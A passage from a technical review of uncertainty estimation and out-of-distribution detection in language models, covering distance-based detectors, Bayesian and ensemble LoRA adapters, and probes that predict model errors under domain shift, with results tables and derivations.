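| New source, same labels (IMDB to SST-2) | RoBERTa-base, Uppaal and colleagues | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| New source and task (20 Newsgroups to RTE) | RoBERTa-base, Uppaal and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| New source and task (SST-2 to six datasets) | LLaMA-7B, Liu and colleagues | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| New classes, news | RoBERTa-base, Uppaal and colleagues | 0.550 | 0.877 |
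| New classes, banking requests | LLaMA-7B, Liu and colleagues | 0.896 | 0.958 |

Fine-tuning helped both models detect new classes. With a new source, it hurt RoBERTa but not LLaMA. Discriminative fine-tuning did hurt LLaMA, though, so the fine-tuning method seems to matter more here than model size. Size helped LLaMA detect new classes before fine-tuning, but RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base on both kinds of shift, so a larger model does not always detect shift better.

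Liu and colleagues' LLaMA tests include no domain shift that leaves the labels unchanged, such as the shift between film and book reviews, so that case remains open for large language models. For a team facing such a shift, the evidence better supports using the pre-trained vectors.

### Pooling and layers

Some of the apparent weakness of distance scores comes from reducing each text to one vector. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with two-token texts. The two token vectors are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in every ID text, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in every OOD text. Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

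The method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a direction $w$ and token vectors $z_1,\dots,z_S$, it computes

$$a_w = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\alpha_s\,w^\top z_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top z_s)}{\sum_{t}\exp(\beta\,w^\top z_t)}$$

and compares the result with the same quantity for all the ID tokens pooled together. The score adds up the squared differences over many directions, which the method learns from ID texts alone. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the ID tokens have $w^\top z$ of 2 and −2, weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and a weighted average of 1.93. Both OOD tokens have $w^\top z = 0$, so their average is 0, and the squared difference is 3.7. Setting $\beta$ to zero makes the weights equal and, with as many directions as coordinates, gives back the Mahalanobis distance.

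The main test used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles:

| OOD text | Mahalanobis AUROC | *AP-OOD* AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 | *AP-OOD* FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 0.975 | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 other publications | 0.864 | 0.985 | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

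The gain is largest in the top row, which is a genuine domain shift because the task is the same but the articles come from another publisher. This shift also causes errors, as models trained on BBC articles often summarise CNN ones as "All images are copyrighted". Even after fine-tuning, the token vectors contained evidence of the new source that their average did not show. The experiment did not include vectors from before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of RoBERTa's loss better pooling would recover.

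The gains were much smaller in English-to-French translation. Average AUROC over eight shifts rose from 0.710 to 0.748, and average FPR95 was still 75.3%. On one set of news texts, AUROC rose only from 0.491 to 0.564.

The choice of layer also matters. Chen and colleagues averaged the token vectors of RoBERTa's first and last layers instead of the last layer alone, which lowered the pre-trained detector's FPR95 on new classes from 56.4% to 47.5% but barely changed it on domain shift. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined layers more systematically in image models, using confidence scores instead of distances. A single middle layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers helped some models, especially versions of CLIP, but made little difference for ordinary image classifiers. Their method, which picks layers using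 unlabelled ID images, lowered one CLIP model's average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, but raised it from 37.4% to 45.6% on one of the four OOD datasets.

### Modelling typical inputs

Distance from a centre has another weakness in high dimensions. If a vector has 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, its distance from the centre averages about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Real examples therefore lie in a thin shell around the centre. A vector at the exact centre is unlike any of them but gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score. This is one way that ranking by distance can rate an unusual input as more typical than real examples.

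Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, confirmed that the vectors of 10,000 harmless prompts lie in this shell, and built a detector that uses neighbours instead of a centre. It uses three text encoders without fine-tuning them on the ID data. Around each ID example it draws a ball just large enough to contain that example's $k$ nearest ID neighbours, then checks whether the new input falls inside any of these balls, and counts how many. It also draws a ball around the new input, sized by its neighbours among the other test inputs, and counts the ID examples inside. A density model fitted to these measurements on ID data gives the final score. Because half the measurements depend on the other test inputs, a text's score can change with its batch.

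The ID data were about 40,000 ordinary chatbot requests, and the OOD data were harmful texts. On OffensEval, a set of tweets, the better version had an AUROC of 0.994. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts, it flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (the reverse of the FPR95 convention used here). But tweets differ from chatbot requests in style as well as harmfulness. On XSTest, whose harmful questions closely resemble harmless ones in wording, the two versions had AUROCs of only 0.580 and 0.679. These results suggest that Ganguly and colleagues' detector responds largely to source and style, which makes it more promising for finding domain shift than harm.

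## Disagreement among several fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning data rarely determine a model's weights completely. Developers can fine-tune a model twice on the same film reviews, changing only the random seed, and get two versions that do equally well on held-out film reviews but disagree about some book reviews. Such disagreement can reveal uncertainty that a single model's probabilities don't show. Methods that use this disagreement have made language models much better calibrated when the domain shifts, but there is little evidence that they find individual wrong answers better than simpler scores do.

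### Two parts of the entropy

Suppose developers have $M$ versions of a classifier, and version $m$ gives label $y$ the probability $p_m(y \mid x)$. Averaging the versions approximates an average over all the weights consistent with the training data:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

The entropy of this average divides exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

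The entropy of the averaged prediction, $H(\bar p)$, equals $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m \log \bar p$. Replacing $\log \bar p$ with $\log p_m - \log(p_m/\bar p)$ splits it into the expected entropy and the mutual information. The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual models, and it estimates data uncertainty. The mutual information is zero only when every model gives the same probabilities, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

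Take three invented book reviews and the probability of "positive" from two versions:

| Review | Version 1 | Version 2 | Entropy of average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Well, that was certainly a book" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| "Bleak and difficult" (of poetry) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| "Unputdownable, sadly for my sleep" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

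The first two reviews have the same average, 50%, and the same total entropy. Both versions are unsure about the first, which is ambiguous, so more training data would not help. They disagree about the second, and training on labelled poetry reviews could resolve the disagreement. If both versions are wrong about the third, the error does not show up in either part of the entropy.

### Ensembles of adapters

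The most direct way to get several versions of a model is to fine-tune it several times. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) does this with LLaMA-13B, usually training five LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. The adapters share one base model in memory, and each adds only 30 megabytes to the base model's 25 gigabytes. At test time, the ensemble runs the input through each adapter and averages the probabilities, so five adapters need about five times the computation of one.

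The adapters differ in their random starting weights and in the order of their training examples. Ensembles usually had better accuracy and calibration than single adapters, though each extra adapter helped less than the one before. On CommonsenseQA, the order of the training examples contributed more to the ensemble's advantage than the starting weights did.

A short derivation shows where the adapters' disagreement comes from. Leaving out the scaling constant, a layer with a LoRA adapter computes $W_0x + BAx$. Training usually starts with $A$ random and $B$ at zero. As in Kumar and colleagues' linear model, plain gradient descent never changes $Au$ for a direction $u$ along which the layer's training inputs have no component. The trained layer's response to $u$ is therefore

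$$W_0u + BA_{\text{start}}u$$

The first term comes from the base model and is the same for all adapters, while the second varies because each adapter starts with a different $A$. Suppose the first term favours the wrong label by a margin of 2, and the second adds 0.3 in one adapter and subtracts 0.3 in another. The two adapters assign probabilities of 91% and 85% to the wrong label, and their mutual information is only 0.005. Adapters can therefore show almost no disagreement on a mistake that comes from the base model.

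Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found that the benefit of an ensemble could vanish when they kept the adapters close to the base model, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalising predictions that differed from the base model's. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) describes ensembles trained with a penalty that treats the pre-trained Mistral-7B as the prior, which also pulls all the adapters towards that model.

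Adapters can also learn the same mistake from their shared training data. If "bleak" is criticism in every film review they are trained on, all the adapters will learn that and may misclassify praise for bleak poetry as criticism.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph's results include a clear case of shared overconfidence. They trained an ensemble on only 411 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. On test questions with no domain shift, it answered 41% correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 40%. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 81%. Confidence that high is possible only if most of the adapters put high probability on the same answers, many of them wrong.

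### Cheaper ways to get a spread

Other methods train one adapter and create variations of it. The simplest uses dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Leaving dropout on at test time gives a slightly different prediction on each pass. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found that using five passes improved only marginally on a single adapter, and much less than using five separately trained adapters did.

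**Laplace-LoRA**, introduced in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), fits a Gaussian distribution around an adapter after ordinary training. Its covariance is

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $F$ measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights and $\lambda$ sets the prior. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight that the data determine well, with a curvature of 99, has a variance of 0.01, while a weight that the data don't constrain has a variance of 1. If a logit changes by 2 for each unit of the weight, its variance is 0.04 in the first case and 4 in the second. The method treats the logits as a linear function of the weights, samples logits from the resulting distribution and averages their softmax probabilities. A rank-8 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 6 million weights, far too many for a full covariance matrix, so the method approximates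 $F$ with a more compact structure.

**BLoB**, from *BLoB* (2024), learns the spread during training. It keeps $B$ fixed for each prediction and gives every entry of $A$ a Gaussian distribution $q$ with its own mean and variance. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid A, B)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\bigr)$$

The first term favours distributions whose samples fit the labels. The second penalises departures from a prior $p(A)$, which stops the variances from shrinking to zero. At test time, the method draws several versions of $A$ and averages their predictions. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this training by adding Gaussian noise to a trained adapter. It searches for the largest noise scale that keeps performance on in-distribution data within a chosen tolerance.

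**C-LoRA** (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) makes the spread depend on the input. It places a small random matrix $E_x$ between the two LoRA factors, so the correction becomes $BE_xA$. With rank 8, $E_x$ has only 64 entries, and a small network predicts their means and variances from the input. Rahmati and colleagues intend this randomness to represent data uncertainty, but the entropy formula would count disagreement between samples of $E_x$ as mutual information, so the split between data and model uncertainty doesn't have its usual meaning here.

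**Bayesian-LoRA** (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both $A$ and $B$ random. It generates each from its own small random matrix (9 by 9 in the main experiments), using learned projections to expand that matrix to full size and then adding noise. A learned transformation lets the small matrices have non-Gaussian distributions. The method adds about 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million.

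**Bayesian routing** applies to mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many subnetworks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) tested six versions on IBM's Granite 3.1, a 3-billion-parameter model with 40 experts per layer. Three make the router's weights random, two make its scores for the experts random, and one learns how randomly to pick experts for each token. The best version predicts a Gaussian distribution over the scores, averages the resulting selection probabilities over 35 samples, and picks the experts from that average. Sampling happens only in the routers, so the full model runs just once. This takes little compute, but it produces one answer distribution instead of several, so mutual information between answers can't be computed.

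Lin and colleagues timed several of the methods relative to a single adapter:

| Method | What is random | Samples or adapters | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Starting weights and data order | 3 | 3× |
| Dropout | Which units are off | 4 | 4× |
| Laplace-LoRA | Weights around a trained adapter | not applicable | 4.4× |
| BLoB | $A$ | 4 | 6.3× |
| Bayesian-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | 4 | 2.8× |

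Training took 11% longer with BLoB than with an ordinary adapter, 12% longer with Laplace-LoRA and 23% longer with Bayesian-LoRA. Li estimates that the Bayesian routers add at most 2.6% to active memory and 2.3% to computation.

The timings depend on the implementation. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared methods with ten samples each and found no sampling method significantly faster than the others. Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that, on SST-2's film reviews, an ensemble was more than ten times as fast as Laplace-LoRA at inference. The ensemble also had better accuracy and a better Brier score, while Laplace-LoRA had a marginally lower ECE.

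### From OpenBookQA to other questions

Researchers often test these methods by fine-tuning a model on OpenBookQA's science questions. The two ARC datasets, which also contain school science questions, serve as small shifts, and specialist exam questions as large ones. Lin and colleagues ran this test with Llama-2-7B. The table averages their results over the two ARC sets and over four MMLU subject areas (computer science, engineering, law and health).

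| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | MMLU accuracy | MMLU ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 77.7% | 9.8% | 72.8% | 19.0% | 42.2% | 35.5% |
| Dropout | 77.7% | 8.8% | 72.5% | 18.5% | 41.9% | 35.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 77.7% | 7.2% | 72.4% | 7.9% | 43.3% | 18.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.1% | 3.5% | 73.9% | 4.3% | 42.7% | 17.2% |
| BLoB | 81.5% | 3.8% | 72.0% | 7.5% | 42.9% | 19.2% |
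| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6% | 5.7% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 43.1% | 15.2% |

Calibration improved most, in percentage points, on the large shifts. Bayesian-LoRA cut ECE by 4 points on OpenBookQA, 12 on ARC and 20 on MMLU. But the single adapter's ECE was also much higher on MMLU, and a large error remained. Laplace-LoRA removed 77% of the ECE on ARC but only 52% on MMLU, and Bayesian-LoRA removed 65% and 57%. The ranking of the two methods also varied by subject. In engineering, Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE, at 12.8% compared with 20.4% for Bayesian-LoRA.

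None of the methods clearly improved accuracy on MMLU. Temperature scaling cannot change a model's answers, yet its accuracy there is a point above the single adapter's, so differences of that size are probably noise between runs. Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, and its ECE is close to BLoB's on both shifts.

Rahmati and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B, with chemistry and physics questions as the large shifts. These are the average ECEs, with ten samples for BLoB and C-LoRA:

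| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC | Chemistry and physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 15.3% | 22.8% | 33.0% |
| Ensemble | 14.0% | 18.9% | 21.4% |
| BLoB | 3.8% | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| C-LoRA | 4.0% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The ensemble helped mainly on the large shifts. C-LoRA did about as well as BLoB, so making the spread depend on the input had no visible advantage. C-LoRA was also less accurate on OpenBookQA, at 78.3% compared with 81.4%.

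Results for the same method can differ greatly between studies. Using Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, Rahmati and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 35.7% for Laplace-LoRA, while Lin and colleagues report 3.5%. Samplawski and colleagues also found that Laplace-LoRA performed inconsistently across datasets.

The small shifts in this test may hardly be shifts. In Lin and colleagues' results, an ordinary adapter trained on OpenBookQA had 67.9% accuracy and 22.2% ECE on ARC-Challenge, while an adapter trained on ARC-Challenge itself did worse on both, with 64.9% and 26.1%. Samplawski and colleagues call the OpenBookQA test a poor one because results depend mostly on the model's knowledge before fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%. The large shifts have a related problem, since questions on medicine or law are harder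 as well as different.

Li used the same kind of test to measure OOD detection. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, he scored inputs by the entropy of the model's output and, for the best Bayesian router, also by the variance of its expert scores. The table gives AUROCs for telling OpenBookQA questions from others:

| Router and score | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
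| Ordinary, output entropy | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.783 | 0.762 |
| Dropout, output entropy | 0.611 | 0.697 | 0.802 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian scores, output entropy | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.843 | 0.853 |
| Gaussian scores, router variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.834 | 0.844 |

On average, the best Bayesian router raised the AUROC over the fine-tuned model's by only 0.01 on the small shifts and by 0.08 on the large ones. The direct measure of the router's uncertainty did slightly worse than ordinary output entropy in all four tests.

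### Whether better calibration finds more errors

With two labels, temperature scaling can greatly reduce ECE without changing the order of the confidence scores, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. A lower ECE therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be better at withholding the answers it is likely to get wrong, a benefit Lin and colleagues attribute to better calibration. Temperature scaling matched BLoB's ECE in their shift tests, so an ECE improvement of that size is not evidence that sampling separates right answers from wrong ones any better.

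Negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy, is more informative because it depends on how well the probabilities distinguish between questions as well as on their overall level. Giving each of four options 25% scores $\log 4 = 1.39$. On the law questions, the best method, Bayesian-LoRA, scored 1.42, slightly worse than this uniform guess. C-LoRA also scored 1.42 on physics, again the best result in its comparison. Bayesian-LoRA did better on computer science (1.22) and health (1.20).

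Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions about medical images, then added heavy noise to the test images. On wrong answers, an ordinary adapter still had low entropy, while BLoB, Laplace-LoRA and similar methods had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive. High entropy on wrong answers is useful only if entropy on right answers stays lower, which this comparison did not measure.

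AUROC for telling datasets apart doesn't answer the question either. In some of Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph's shift tests, confidence detected OOD questions with an AUROC of about 0.5 or less, with or without an ensemble. Accuracy on those questions had risen during fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect that a model cannot detect inputs it has learned to handle. A better test, missing from these OpenBookQA comparisons, would measure how well mutual information separates right from wrong answers on shifted data, and compare it with the confidence of a single adapter after temperature scaling.

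Some evidence suggests that disagreement is useful for choosing what to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples of a task that matches graphs to equations, then repeatedly added the ten examples with the highest mutual information and retrained the model. Every sampling method reached a better log-likelihood than single adapters that chose examples by entropy. But they also found that Bayesian methods generally give better uncertainty estimates when training data are scarce, and that this advantage fades as the training set grows. Part of the gain may therefore come from better predictions rather than better choices of what to label.

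## Probes trained to predict a model's errors

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to predict whether the model's answer is right. Unlike the scores described so far, it learns directly from examples of errors. Probes work well on questions like those in their training data, but because that data comes from one distribution, they can fail under the shift they are meant to reveal. In the largest comparison described here, the probability the model gave to its own answer predicted errors better than almost every probe when the questions differed from the probes' training data.

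### From labelled answers to an error score

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Have the language model answer questions whose correct answers are known.
2. Label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.
3. Record the model's internal state for each answer, such as the hidden-state vector $h$ at one layer or the attention weights between tokens.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from that record.

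The simplest classifier is linear:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The model already computes $h$ while answering, so the probe adds almost no computation. It also needs few labels. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, got most of the benefit from 128 to 256 labelled answers. For a fine-tuned model, those answers should come from held-out data, because a model that gets nearly all its training examples right leaves the probe few errors to learn from.

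Developers also have to choose a layer, the tokens to read, a way of pooling them into one vector, and a definition of "correct". The probe can read the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so a probe can score well above chance from a superficial cue.

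### The prediction-rejection ratio

Suppose a system withholds its answers one at a time, starting with the least certain. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much this raises the accuracy of the remaining answers, compared with a perfect ordering:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the average accuracy of the remaining answers over the whole process. Take four answers that a score ranks, from least to most certain, as wrong, right, wrong, right:

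| Answers kept | Accuracy, this score | Accuracy, perfect order | Accuracy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 66.7% | 79.2% | 50% |

The PRR is 16.7/29.2 = 0.57, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative value is worse than chance. The AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones is 0.75, because the wrong answer ranks as less certain in three of the four pairs. PRR also works when answers get partial marks.

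### ProbeDrift

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to see how performance changes as the test questions differ more from the probe's training data. Their framework, ProbeDrift, uses the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three test datasets, SciQ (science), TriviaQA (trivia) and CoQA (conversational questions), require answers of about two words. Three others, PubMedQA (biomedical research) and two sets of news articles to summarise, require longer text. Each probe had 1,800 training examples, and only their source changed, so the tests isolate the effect of the shift between the probe's training data and the test questions.

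The main rival was sequence probability, the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. It is the counterpart for generated text of a classifier's maximum softmax probability. It needs no training, so its result is the same in all five settings. The table gives PRRs for Llama, with correctness measured by AlignScore, a program that rates how well an answer agrees with the reference:

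| Probe's training data | Short answers, middle-layer probe | Short answers, last-layer probe | Short answers, sequence probability | Long answers, middle-layer probe | Long answers, sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
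| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat sequence probability only when its training and test questions came from the same dataset, and on Gemma it scored lower even then (0.58 against 0.64). Stacey and colleagues tested eleven probes and combinations. Only one, which combined sequence probability with Mahalanobis distances, beat sequence probability on short answers under any shift, and by just 0.02. On long answers, neither probing nor sequence probability was much use after a shift.

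The values in the third row are lower than those in the fourth because a dataset for the same task can still differ a lot from the test data. For the short-answer tests, the single same-task dataset was MedQUAD, a collection of medical questions. The mixture in the second row includes other short-answer datasets, so it is closer to the test questions. All of these shifts are larger than the one from film reviews to book reviews.

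The table reports single training runs, and some of its figures may be slightly too high. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the middle-layer probe with five random seeds on three of the datasets, its average PRR fell from 0.36 to 0.31 with the test dataset left out of training, and from 0.30 to 0.22 with training on a different task.

Earlier papers often reported more favorable results. Stacey and colleagues' survey includes 13 that tested probes out of distribution, and seven of these reported a method that, on average, outperformed every method it was compared with. None of the seven compared its method with both a score based on token probabilities and a simple probe on a middle layer.

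### Layers, tokens and pooling

Some design choices hardly matter until the data shift, so testing a probe only on its own dataset gives little reason to prefer the better design. In a smaller version of ProbeDrift, averaged over Llama and Gemma, moving the probe from the middle layer to the last lowered its PRR from 0.58 to 0.52 on its own dataset, and from 0.25 to −0.05 when it was trained on a different task. Pooling showed a similar pattern across six language models. On the probe's own dataset, averaging the vectors of all the answer tokens gave 0.59, and using only the last answer token gave 0.57. After training on a different task, the figures were 0.20 and 0.08.

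The middle layer isn't always the best one to probe. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a layer eight layers later worked better. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer was between 56% and 70% of the way through each of five models.

The type of classifier made less difference. Small neural networks of several designs and a linear probe fitted by gradient descent transferred about equally well. Linear regression solved in one step did much worse, scoring 0.39 on its own dataset and 0.12 when the test dataset was left out of training. Quadrupling the training data raised the Llama probe's PRR on left-out datasets only from 0.36 to 0.40.

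### Why probes fail after a shift

A probe could fail because the model's internal state no longer contains information about correctness, or because the state now encodes it differently. Stacey and colleagues' evidence favours the second explanation. When they trained and tested a separate linear probe on each dataset, the probes still worked. They also fitted a simple regression on two combinations of hidden-state coordinates and measured how well it ranked answers by correctness. On PubMedQA, its rank correlation with correctness was 0.35 when trained on PubMedQA but −0.07 when trained on the other datasets. The regression trained on the other datasets had a correlation of 0.62 on its own training data.

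Armstrong and colleagues compared how hidden states differ between right and wrong answers on three tasks: science questions from ARC-Challenge, high-school biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. For each task, they averaged this difference to get a direction that points towards correctness. In two of three small models, the directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.15 in absolute value.

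To see what this does to a probe, suppose that right and wrong answers differ by $d$ standard deviations along the best direction, with equal Gaussian noise in every direction. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to that direction has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 1.5$, a well-aimed probe has an AUROC of 0.86, while one with a cosine of 0.15 has 0.56. All the information is still present, but the probe reads almost none of it.

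The angle between the directions can't be the whole explanation. Armstrong and colleagues' ARC direction was nearly perpendicular to the MMLU biology direction, but it also helped models choose answers in related MMLU subjects. Noise in directions estimated from only fifty examples would also make them look less alike than they are.

Fine-tuning a language model may make its existing probes less reliable. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines probes for a text's authorship, not for errors. These probes transferred between base models and their post-trained versions with little loss when applied to tokens within the text, but less well when applied at the position where the model forms its answer. If error probes behave the same way, a team should recheck an old probe after fine-tuning, especially one applied to the last token.

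### The choice of correctness label

A probe learns to predict its training label, which may not be the same as correctness. For example, AlignScore gives low marks to PubMedQA answers that consist only of "yes" or "no", so a probe can gain something by recognising the format. Stacey and colleagues tried replacing AlignScore with marks from GPT-5 acting as a judge. These are the PRRs of Llama's middle-layer probe on PubMedQA:

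| Training label | Test label | Same dataset | Dataset left out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

When the dataset is left out of training, the same AlignScore-trained probe looks useless by one test label and moderately useful by the other, so part of the collapse on long answers comes from how the test measures correctness. Measurement doesn't explain all of it, because performance over the three long-answer datasets still falls from 0.33 to 0.14 when the judge's marks are used.

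The language-model judge matches human judgement better than AlignScore does, at least for right-or-wrong labels. Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 SciQ answers. AlignScore, with a cut-off of 0.5, matched the person's verdict on 60% of them, while a Gemini model matched it on 94%. Stacey and colleagues found AlignScore about as good as their judge at predicting which of two SciQ answers a person would prefer. The two results are compatible, because a score can rank answers well even when 0.5 is a poor cut-off.

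Even with accurate labels, a probe can rely on superficial cues, such as wrong answers being longer. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed a training task that removes such cues. They add "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether the added word is accurate. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers get an accurate word, so answer length doesn't help the probe.

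The probes were trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. For Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary probe had AUROCs of 0.769 on TriviaQA, 0.654 on HaluEval and 0.541 on PopQA, while the new probe had 0.759, 0.745 and 0.653. Across three language models, the new probe did better in five of the six tests under domain shift. The two probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

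### Falling back on sequence probability

Stacey and colleagues' own remedy is to trust the probe less as inputs become less familiar. Their hybrid back-off method computes the Mahalanobis distance of each test example from the probe's training data, then finds the share $R$ of training examples with a smaller distance. The combined uncertainty is

$$U = (1-W)\,U_{\text{probe}} + W\,U_{\text{sequence}}, \qquad W = \min(1,\ R + 0.5)$$

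The probe's uncertainty and the uncertainty from sequence probability are both ranks within the test set, so they are on the same scale. An example farther out than 30% of the training data gets 80% of its score from sequence probability, and an example beyond the median gets its whole score from sequence probability. Even on in-distribution data, the probe's average weight is only 12.5% if the distances are spread as they are in training.

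That small weight is enough to improve results on Llama's short answers. The method's PRR was 0.66 on the probe's own dataset and 0.61 with the test dataset left out, above both the probe and sequence probability. Under the larger shifts it was 0.57, the same as sequence probability. On Gemma, with the test dataset left out, the method's PRR was 0.61, below the 0.64 for sequence probability alone.

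The method is limited by the quality of its fallback. On Llama's long answers, where sequence probability is no better than chance, the method lowered the probe's PRR on its own dataset from 0.32 to 0.20. It also ranks the whole test set at once, so a live system would need a stored set of answers to rank each new one against.

### Compressed features

Another approach is to give the probe less to learn from. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input on seven benchmarks, which they grouped by format into short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. One of the 19, "internal variance", reduces the model's internal state to three numbers. Two of them measure how much the hidden states differ across layers, and the third is the average entropy of the model's token predictions. With $\bar h_l$ for the average hidden state at layer $l$ of $L$, the first number is

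$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert \bar h_l\rVert}\right\rVert$$

It is zero when the vectors at all layers point the same way. The next table gives average AUROCs for linear probes. The first column averages five language models, and the others are for Qwen3-8B alone:

| Probe's input | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
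| Attention to the question relative to the answer so far | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The detailed inputs were better on familiar data and when only the dataset changed, but internal variance was better when the format also changed. The ranking varied between language models, so these results aren't a reliable guide to choosing an input.

Srey and colleagues then took probes trained on all seven benchmarks and tested them on factual claims from longer texts about books, cities, films and other subjects. The best of these probes did about as well as the best method that needed no training, scoring 0.687 against 0.684 for Qwen3-8B, 0.615 against 0.627 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.664 against 0.662 for Llama-3.1-8B.

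ProbeDrift and Srey and colleagues both found that probes lose much of their accuracy under large shifts, and that results on data like their training data don't predict which design will transfer. Srey and colleagues' small losses on "same task" data are consistent with this, because they come from changes such as TriviaQA to SciQ, which are much milder than ProbeDrift's change from medical questions to trivia.

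They also found token probabilities much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.572 on home data, but their score averages the highest token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The way token probabilities are combined can affect results substantially. When Stacey and colleagues replaced sequence probability with perplexity, which corrects for length, Llama's PRR on SciQ fell from 0.58 to 0.20.

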